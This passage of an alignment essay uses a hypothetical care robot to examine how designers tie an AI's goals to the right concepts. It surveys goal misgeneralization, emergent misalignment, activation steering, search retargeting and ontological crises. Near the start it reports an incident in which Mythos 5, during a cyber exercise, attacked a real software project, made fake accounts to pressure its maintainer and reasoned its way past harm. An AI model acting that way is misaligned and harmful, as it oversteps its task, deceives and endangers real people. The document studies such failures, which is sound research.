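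A low figure doesn't always mean that the words worked. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was mostly about the act being harmful or outside the task. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs the model stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

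#### The July 2026 incident

These exercises followed a real incident in July 2026, when UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

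Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether better information would have prevented the attack. They replayed the task from just before it, simulating every outside response. They edited the model's own summary of its work so far to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In separate conversations, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

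With about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With sixteen edits, it still attacked in every run. With those edits and a section that told it outright not to attack, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

So Mythos 5 could apply the word "harm" correctly to the case, but it didn't act accordingly. We should likewise expect a care robot to answer correctly when asked whether it would be wrong to sedate a man to make him smile, but we shouldn't rely on that answer to predict what the robot will do. Other models, including some from OpenAI, showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, though its size depended on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

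One explanation is that the concept of harm played no part in what Mythos 5 did. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The written reasoning in the other runs did not mention such harm, though it may omit things that affected the outcome.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour a somewhat different explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments that the maintainer must be simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such tools would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. If this is right, a system can break a rule against harming real people by misjudging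 who is real, even if it understands harm correctly. Every condition in a written rule is another pointer, and a system intent on finishing a task may get around whichever one is least firmly tied to its intended meaning.

The plain prohibition did much better than the sixteen facts, cutting attacks from 100 percent of runs to 12 percent. This suggests that words naming the act itself constrain a model more reliably than words that require a judgement about the situation. But 25 runs of one model is weak evidence. A list of forbidden acts also can't cover the cases nobody foresaw, which is the reason for using a word like "harm".

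All of this comes from cybersecurity exercises, where the assigned task is to break into systems, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training in good conduct carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not see the details of that training. Anthropic, which could, investigated its own related incidents and found that this kind of biased reasoning had become less common across its released models. It could not identify a single root cause.

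## Making the system act on the concept

Suppose the designers have found the variable for the father's contentment and are sure it is the right one. The robot may still do nothing about it, just as Mythos 5 judged correctly that an attack would do harm and attacked anyway. The designers have four main ways to make behaviour depend on the variable:

| Method | What the designers do | What the method requires |
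|---|---|---|
| Reward | Read the variable during training and reward the robot when it is high | The reading stays accurate as training changes the network, and the robot learns to pursue contentment rather than something that goes with it |
| Examples | Train the robot on cases of good care | The network generalises from the cases to the intended concept |
| Steering | Add the concept's direction to the activations while the robot runs | Later layers respond to the direction by acting differently |
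| Retargeting | Find the part of the network that searches for plans and rewrite its target | The network has such a part, with a target that designers can change |

### A correct reward can teach the wrong goal

The designers could use a probe's reading of contentment as the reward. Training would then adjust the same network that the probe reads, so it could raise the reward either by making the robot better at comforting people or by shifting the activations so that the probe indicates contentment whatever happens. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the network instead, training can't change the copy, but the robot may still learn to produce situations where the probe gives a high reading even though people aren't content.

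Even a perfect reading of the robot's world model would not determine what the robot learns to want. *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent whose value function guides its plans by scoring things in its world model. Programmers can base the reward on anything they choose, such as a button press, but the value function can take only the agent's learned latent variables as inputs. The learning algorithm therefore has to infer which variable to credit for each reward, and it may pick the wrong one. The post compares this to Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, when she was coming down with flu. Similarly, a penalty for lying could teach the agent to avoid lying or only to avoid getting caught.

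*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this kind of mistake in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The reward was correct, with 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, but the coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a program that only moved right and jumped at random.

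More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

This fix was easy because the researchers knew which mistake to look for and could move the coin. Designers can do the same for smiles by including drugged men in the training cases, but they can't do it for mistakes that show up only in cases nobody can label.

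Looking inside the agent for its goal could also have misled the researchers. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted its future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. The critic's values suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but its behaviour fitted "go right" better.

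### Examples that teach too much

Training can also make a model act on a much broader concept than its designers intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave finished language models a little extra training (fine-tuning) on code with security holes that nobody had asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material.

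The models in the teaching-material comparison also learned to write insecure code, but the apparent reason for writing it was different. This suggests that the models learned from what the examples implied about the writer's character, which fits the persona selection model.

A model could instead learn the narrow lesson, "write insecure code". *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models can learn it, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. It also reports that a preregistered survey of experts failed to predict the effect. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the same team penalised changes in behaviour outside medicine, which produced models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. Changing only the pace of training does not seem to be enough. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*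 tested 29 learning schedules on one model and data set, and none improved behaviour elsewhere without also raising the error on the training data.

The care robot's designers could use the same kind of penalty to keep a lesson narrow, but they would have to decide beforehand how far the lesson should extend. They might train the robot to leave trivial worries, such as sneezes, out of its reports to the daughter, and the robot might learn that families are better off not knowing things. Harmless data can also have surprising effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a case in which outdated bird classifications shifted a model's apparent identity.

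### Adding a direction to the activations

With steering, the designers leave the network's parameters alone and change its activations as it runs. Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, do this for character traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in words. An automated procedure collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

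v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait).

The designers then replace h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. They can also track the component of h along v to see whether the trait is becoming stronger.

According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the persona vectors work found evidence that emergent misalignment comes from models adopting bad personas in training, and that the vectors can reduce it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this explanation. They tested 12 combinations of model and harmful training data on 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each question lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's activations. Questions closer to the centre got more harmful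 answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the effect by 52.5 percent on average.

If training had made the models adopt one evil character in every situation, their harmfulness should hardly have depended on distance from the training data. In models that the researchers told to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation with distance. But this is weaker evidence against personas playing any part, since a model could adopt a bad persona more readily in situations that resemble its training. The comparison was also noisy. For models told to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and the harmfulness scores came from an AI judge whose ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings.

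Li and colleagues' most useful result for steering a system is that removing a "misalignment" direction can make a model more misaligned if the direction was found in a closely related model. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5 percent of answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the figure to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent.

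Some directions do carry over to a fine-tuned model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adding an honesty direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4 and 74.6 percent in two versions of the method, but 24.2 and 20.8 percent of answers were still misaligned, so reduced honesty was only part of the problem. Steering vectors can also produce broad misalignment themselves, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports.

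Surface features of the data complicate all these results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that answer length largely explained why a handful of good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again and go through the cycle repeatedly.

The father's contentment also differs from honesty in being a fact about someone other than the robot. Honesty is the robot's own trait, so strengthening it changes how the robot acts. If the designers add the contentment direction to the robot's activations, the robot will probably act as if he were already content, and so have less reason to comfort him. To make the robot want him to be content, they have to change whatever connects its beliefs to its plans.

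### Moving the cheese in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Turner, looked for such a connection in a network from the earlier work by Langosco and colleagues. The 3.5-million-parameter network steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to that corner. The researchers could predict its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the fork where the two routes part. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. The network therefore has at least two goals, and the situation determines which one it follows.

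About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers looked through them and found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

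Next, they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a spot of their choosing. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct route. On 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even with a probability of roughly 0.695 per step, the mouse would take ten correct steps in a row only about 3 percent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Spots far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which means other parts of the network also track it.

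This edit partly controls where the mouse goes, but the mouse's goal is still cheese. In effect, the edit gives the network a false belief about where the cheese is. Similarly, when Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations, the effect was often the same as hiding the cheese. Adding that difference did not make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly. The care robot's designers need to change what kind of thing the robot pursues, and contentment is not a location they could edit in this way.

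### Reading and changing a plan

A network that plans ahead might offer a better place to intervene. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward alone, without a built-in world model or planning procedure.

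The researchers trained probes to read, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, these directions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the marked squares. The agent extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and it appeared to drop routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the plans the probes read became more accurate.

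To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and an arrow where the long route began. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| What the researchers rerouted | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
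|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path (200 levels) | 90 to 99 percent, depending on the layer | 28 to 34 percent |
| The path of a box (200 levels) | 56 to 81 percent | 4 to 32 percent |

These edits changed the route. The agent still pushed every box onto a marked square, so its goal was the same as before.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar network in more detail and found that individual channels carried the plan. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements changed its next move as intended in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for edits based on probes. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The researchers understood the planning process well enough to improve it. When they multiplied the weights of the path-lengthening connections by 1.4, a network trained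 on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a learned goal by internal reasoning. They also found that part of this goal, a preference for short routes, is not stored as a goal. The network learned the preference because the training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, but its path channels don't record how long a route is. Paths grow a few squares at a time, and a shorter one usually connects first and is chosen. Because the preference comes from how the search works, replacing the network's target would leave it in place. This is harmless in Sokoban, but a care robot that tends to take whichever plan it completes first could favour the drug over a long talk.

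### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's 2022 proposal, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, would apply this kind of intervention to a general system. Designers would find the concept they want in the AI's world model, find the internal process that searches for plans, and rewire that process to search for ways to achieve the concept. If this worked, it would solve the installation problem, because designers would set the goal directly instead of hoping that training produced it. The specification problem would remain, and Wentworth expects that designers would have to combine the AI's own concepts to express the target rather than find a single concept that already matches it.

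The proposal assumes that the AI has suitable concepts and a general-purpose search process that can take different targets. Wentworth adds that designers would probably need to repeat the retargeting throughout training. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the systems people care about would contain such a search. Considering every possible plan takes far too much computation, so a capable system has to rely on rules of thumb that suggest a few good ones. If it comes up with ten plans and picks the best, the result depends mostly on how it came up with those ten, and changing how it picks won't add better ones. For example, a robot that has learned to think only of ways to make people smile could, at best, pick the most comforting of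 ten ways to make somebody smile.

Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a guide to any destination. He also argued that something in the human brain must be retargetable, because the same person can do tasks as different as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah accepted that a system might be built this way, with a search that calls itself on smaller problems and an outermost call that designers could redirect. He still expected real systems to depend more on skills specific to their training.

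Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many shortcuts for judging who is winning. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible instead of winning, the search would still run, but most of the shortcuts would be useless. A retargeted AI might therefore be much worse at its new goal than at its old one, and lose out to unaltered systems. This seems tolerable for the care robot, because a slightly clumsy robot whose goal is the father's contentment is better than a skilful one whose goal is to make him smile. It is a bigger problem for developers who compete with each other.

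*The pointer resolution problem* raises a different objection, that the AI may have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but only very fuzzy ones. A system needs a concept to be only as precise as its training tasks require, but a powerful search would rely on it much more heavily than those tasks do.

Nobody has retargeted a general system in this way. The maze experiment changed where a fixed goal appeared to be, and the Sokoban experiments changed the route to a fixed goal. Current AI agents are retargetable in the sense that they take on many different tasks when asked, but that doesn't show that they have a single search process with a single target. If MIRI is right to expect a tangle with no distinct goal slot, they don't have one.

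### How much a small error costs

All four methods are likely to tie the system's behaviour to something slightly different from what the designers meant. How much this matters depends on how hard the system optimises and what kinds of errors it makes.

Suppose a robot has many options, and their true values V follow a standard normal distribution. The robot can see only a proxy P = V + E, where the error E is independent of V and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The best estimate of an option's true value is then P/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8P. If the robot picks the option with the highest proxy out of 1,000, that proxy averages about 3.62 and the option's true value averages about 2.9. With perfect knowledge, the robot would have averaged 3.24. The proxy overstates the value of the chosen option, but the robot still gets almost 90 percent of what it would get with perfect knowledge,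 and it would get the same share with a million options.

Now suppose that E follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much heavier tails. Let half of all errors be smaller than 0.34, just as before. The average true value of the chosen option becomes:

| Number of options | Perfect knowledge | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
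| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 0.00 |

An option picked at random has an average value of 0. With heavy-tailed error, picking the higher-scoring of two options improves on this, but picking the highest-scoring of a thousand gives almost no improvement. The largest error among a thousand options is typically over 100, while the true values rarely exceed 3, so the option chosen is nearly always the one with the largest error. Selection would work better if the true values also had heavy tails, because some of the top scores would then belong to excellent options.

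Nobody knows which column describes a learned concept of contentment. In ordinary situations, its errors may be small and light-tailed. Heavy tails seem more likely once the robot can invent its own drugs or routines, since those can be unlike anything in its training. Tests on ordinary cases would show little difference between the two kinds of error.

Turner has argued that this picture fits only some agents. An agent that tries to maximize an evaluation's output will look for inputs that the evaluation scores too highly. An agent that wants the father to be content uses its evaluations to work out how to help him, and has no reason to look for plans that would fool it. The daughter doesn't search for the thought that would most convince her that her father is well, because she can see that it wouldn't help him. In the heavy-tailed example, an agent that understood its own errors would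 take a score of 100 as a sign that something was wrong, and choose an option with a lower score.

This is a good answer for mistakes the robot would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't help if the robot's concept differs from the daughter's. If what the robot learned to value includes the calm of a sedated man, sedating her father doesn't exploit an error in its evaluation. The robot wants that result, so thinking more carefully about its own errors would give it no reason to stop.

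## Keeping the goal when the world model changes

Suppose the designers have successfully tied the care robot's goal to its variable for the father's contentment. The robot keeps learning, and a year later it may predict him better with a new model that tracks his sleep, hormones and habits of speech but has no variable for contentment. Its goal is still a function of that variable, so the robot can no longer work out how well any plan meets the goal.

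De Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

A designer could avoid the crisis by preventing the agent from changing its model, but such an agent would never be very capable. The designer could also make the goal depend only on observations, as AIXI's does, because the range of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc rejects this because observations are only a proxy for what people want.

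### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc works with models that have a finite list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with some probability, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state. The agent has a utility U(t) for every state t of its old model. To evaluate a state s of its new model, it uses a map φ that gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state:

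U′(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) · U(t)

If a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, its utility is 0.7 times the first old state's utility plus 0.3 times the second's.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc pairs it with a second map from old states to new ones, and looks for a pair that lets the agent use either model in place of the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. The same should work in the other direction, and corresponding states should produce the same observations. A program measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds them up, and adjusts both maps in small steps to reduce the total. It matches states by how they behave, not by their names.

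In the paper's one example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, which gives one more point for each square further right.

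| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect, although the models match only approximately. A step right from the middle of the five squares always leads to the fourth, but a prediction made through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

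De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It applies only to finite lists of states, and it assumes the agent's sensors, possible actions and time steps stay the same. The program also found several maps that no small adjustment could improve, so the result depends partly on where the search starts.

The corridor is an easy test because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. Only one state in each model produces the observation "right end", so the method can match those two states by their observations alone. For a goal like contentment, the method would have to rely much more on how the hidden states change. If two hidden states behave alike, the method can't distinguish them.

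Colthurst (2013) objected that the translated utility may not be what the agent would want. Suppose an agent wants to get as far along a line as possible, and its utility is its position, from 0 to 9. It then learns that each position contains ten smaller ones, so the line now has positions 0 to 99. Positions 40 to 49 all get the old position's utility of 4, so the agent would gain nothing by moving from 40 to 49. A commenter replied that de Blanc's map uses probabilities and can smooth out such steps, as it does for the middle square in the table.

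That answers the example, but Colthurst's broader point was that designers also have to supply preferences about how to extend a goal. They might favour utility functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. If a robot is cautious about risking one resource and then discovers a previously unknown one, its old goal doesn't determine how cautious to be with the new one. Colthurst was more optimistic about finding the map, since evidence for a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. For example, special relativity changed which velocities are possible, but it also included a rule for combining them.

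### The diamond maximiser

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) replaced the vague concept of contentment with a precise one. The task is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Yudkowsky considered even this an extremely hard open problem. Paul Christiano commented that he doubted it was much easier than the problem people really care about.

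*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky started, explains why. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict what the webcam will show. Programmers can read these predictions, but they have no general way to find diamonds inside a program, even if it models every atom.

Suppose programmers who know only the physics of 1900 restrict the agent to models of universes made of indivisible atoms. Every atom in these models has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms that are bonded to four other type-6 atoms and nothing else. The programmers can locate the diamonds in every model, but none of the models describes the real universe.

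When the agent sees evidence of nuclear physics, the simplest explanation still available to it is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the webcam. The agent will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer. It isn't clear what it would do in practice, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our universe.

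Letting the agent consider nuclear physics doesn't help unless its utility function also covers nuclear physics. Suppose the agent is 99.9999 percent sure that nuclear physics is correct, but finds no type-6 objects in that model and so counts no diamonds. A plan to make a thousand tonnes of real diamond then has an expected value of zero. A plan that would make one tonne if atoms were indivisible, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of a millionth of a tonne. The agent picks the second plan, although that plan is almost certain to fail.

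People would want the agent to conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and to carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and had no candidate formula for it. Even here, an agent that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, a condition nobody could have thought to write in 1900, before neutrons were discovered.

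Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree on every fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about the answer, because it depends partly on what they value. A formula that rewrote "person" in terms of brain regions would classify chimpanzees as persons or non-persons without anyone having made that value judgment.

#### Finding diamonds again after each change

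The article mainly suggests letting the agent consider any physics, but only in a language whose categories programmers know how to find, such as a language of objects and causes. The hope is that the best model in this language will have a category for diamond. This could fail if the best model turns out to be a description of another program that does the actual modeling, which would hide the categories again.

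If the category exists, the agent needs a way to pick it out every time its model changes. It could search for things that match a description, such as bonding to four of their own kind in a tetrahedron. This resembles Hibbard's specifications and works only if designers can guess how future models will represent carbon. The agent could instead look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Arbital warns that a very advanced AI might come to believe that a distant superintelligence is simulating it and is therefore the most probable cause of the pictures.

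When several things match, the agent could ask its programmers. But to do that it needs a concept of "programmer", which the same discovery could disrupt. One commenter saw no special difficulty here, because whatever process taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. This seems right for a system that learns its concepts from data. The commenter thought the diamond example was misleading because it tempts people to write a goal directly into a fixed model, which everyone already agrees won't work for real goals. But they accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

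Realistic agents would also describe the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, so new physics might not change the category "diamond". But an agent could also face a crisis if it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which could happen long before it discovered any new physics. According to Arbital, though, people may be able to avoid the problem in practice if programmers can read the changes as fast as they happen, or if most changes don't affect the important levels.

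#### An agent that protects its own goal

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner proposes to skip defining "diamond". Developers would start with a network that has already learned about the world, train it early on to value diamonds, and rely on it to protect that value as it becomes more capable. Turner is aiming for an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, rather than a pure maximiser.

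In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares of MIRI objected that such an AI would end up valuing glittering things, stones cut in certain ways, or being near diamonds. Turner asked why it wouldn't also value diamonds, though he agreed that failing to instil that value properly was one of the most likely ways his plan could fail. He also argued that an agent that values diamonds would reject a new utility function that would lead it to make no diamonds.

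This gives the agent a motive to keep its goal through an ontological crisis. De Blanc's agent has no such motive until somebody gives it a map. But the agent also needs a way to apply its goal in the new world model. An agent that wants to keep making diamonds still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, and its training may not have settled that.

### Rescuing a utility function

People go through similar crises and mostly recover. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a rule for recovering: if something you value turns out to consist of something else, then by default you should value that instead. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains only moving particles and no real warmth, or they could conclude that warmth has always been moving particles and value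 hot baths as much as before.

Some values are harder to rescue. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fires as a single thing, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both. If they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had come to value the fluid, it would be silly to start valuing electricity because it was the most similar thing in modern physics. Arbital advises going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because of the Bible and then loses her faith. She may still want to help them, and justify it by common decency instead.

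An AI could not go back in this way if its goal were just a formula about caloric, because it would have no earlier feelings to consult. Its designers would have to keep the examples or instructions that the formula came from and give them more authority than the formula.

Arbital also presents the rule as a recommendation about what to value, which logic alone can't establish. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as one that started caring about moving particles instead. So designers can't assume that an AI will rescue its goal just because it reasons well. It also isn't obvious which beliefs to rescue. Arbital points out that the idea of equal souls created by God contributed to the movement against slavery, and few people would want to discard the moral conclusion along with the theology.

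### Kosoy's fixed base model

Vanessa Kosoy, who had complained that Wentworth's ideal agent never learns, sketched a formal agent that does. It has a fixed base model with a set of states, a reward for each state, and deliberately loose rules about how the states change. For each action, the rules allow a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

Each hypothesis the agent considers has its own states, usually more detailed than those in the base model. The hypothesis also has an interpretation map, which assigns each of these states to a base state in a way that follows the base model's rules. A state's reward is the reward of the base state it maps to.

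The care robot's base model might have two states, "content" with a reward of 1 and "not content" with a reward of 0. Its rules might only limit the father's chance of being content after any action to between 0.1 and 1. One hypothesis might divide his condition into "engaged", "sedated" and "distressed". It predicts that a talk leaves him engaged with probability 0.8 and distressed otherwise, while the drug leaves him engaged with probability 0.3 and sedated otherwise. If the map counts only "engaged" as content, talking has an expected reward of 0.8 and the drug 0.3, so the robot talks to him.

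If the robot later prefers a hypothesis with a hundred states, that hypothesis has its own map to the same two base states. Kosoy's agent considers only models that have such a map, so its goal is meaningful under every model it might come to believe, and no crisis occurs. De Blanc's agent instead has to construct a map between two models that may not match.

However, everything the base model does specify has to be correct. Rules that are too strict exclude the truth, as the models with indivisible atoms did, and rules that are too loose allow wrong interpretations. For example, a second hypothesis could have the same three conditions and the same probabilities, but a map that counts "sedated" as content too. Under that hypothesis, the drug is worth 1. Both hypotheses predict the same photographs, so nothing the robot sees can change their relative probability. If the robot starts out more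 than 71 percent sure of the second one, it will choose the drug, however long it watches him.

The designers could exclude the second hypothesis with a rule that the drug leaves him content at most half the time, but they would have to know in advance that this is true. Kosoy leaves open what such an agent can be sure of learning when hypotheses make the same predictions. In effect, the pointer is now part of the agent's initial beliefs, so the designers have to get it right before learning starts.

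### When nothing corresponds

Some goals have no counterpart in a better model. Pärnpuu calls them warrantless goals and gives the example of searching for your sister when you don't have one. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI can't make ghosts happy if there aren't any, and it would be wrong to settle for making the person believe ghosts are happy.

Several people replied to Wentworth that this is harmless, because if there are no ghosts, there is nothing to do. Demski gave a harder case, in which someone's whole morality is about pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, and they explain honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in those terms. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they would eventually find something else to believe, but they might not trust their first reaction. They would want time to think, or help from someone wiser. An AI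 that predicted their first reaction and acted on it would be treating a moment of confusion as their considered view.

Turner thinks most values would survive. He sees human values as many separate influences on decisions, few of which depend on ghosts, so a person who stops believing in ghosts will still protect their family. The disagreement comes down to how the goal depends on the missing variable. Compare two goals:

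u₁ = family's welfare + honesty + ghosts' happiness

u₂ = ghosts' happiness, which increases with the family's welfare and with honesty

If the ghosts' happiness becomes a constant, u₁ still ranks everything else as before, but u₂ ranks all plans equally. Turner is probably right that people are more like u₁, even those who would describe themselves as u₂. One commenter pointed out that someone who lights incense for ghosts may also like incense or want to fit in. But the care robot's goal has a single input, so if contentment disappears from its model, it has no other values to rank plans by, unless its designers included some.

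#### Depression as a cluster of symptoms

Unlike ghosts, depression in Demski's example corresponds to something real, but with a different structure from the concept. Linking five symptoms directly to one another takes ten connections, while linking each to a single hidden condition takes five. With twenty symptoms, the numbers are 190 and 20. A hidden variable is therefore a convenient summary even if no such condition exists.

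But people who believe depression is a hidden condition think it could be present whatever the symptoms are. If a treatment gets rid of every symptom, the patient's family may still ask whether the depression has gone or is only hidden. In the AI's model of linked symptoms, there may be no further fact that would answer them.

Wentworth proposes looking for a general way to translate between models that reports an error when it fails, instead of returning a wrong result. It might classify someone with all five symptoms as depressed and someone who has never had any as not depressed, then report an error when the family asks about hidden depression. He expects few errors if natural latents are as common as he thinks, but he says there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors that remain.

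Demski objects to imposing a fixed translation rule from outside, because people also have preferences about how to handle a mismatch. He proposes that the AI use whichever models people trust to track depression. People should then expect the AI's estimates to correlate with the truth about depression, as they understand it. They shouldn't ask for a correlation with their own estimates, because the AI could achieve that by fooling them.

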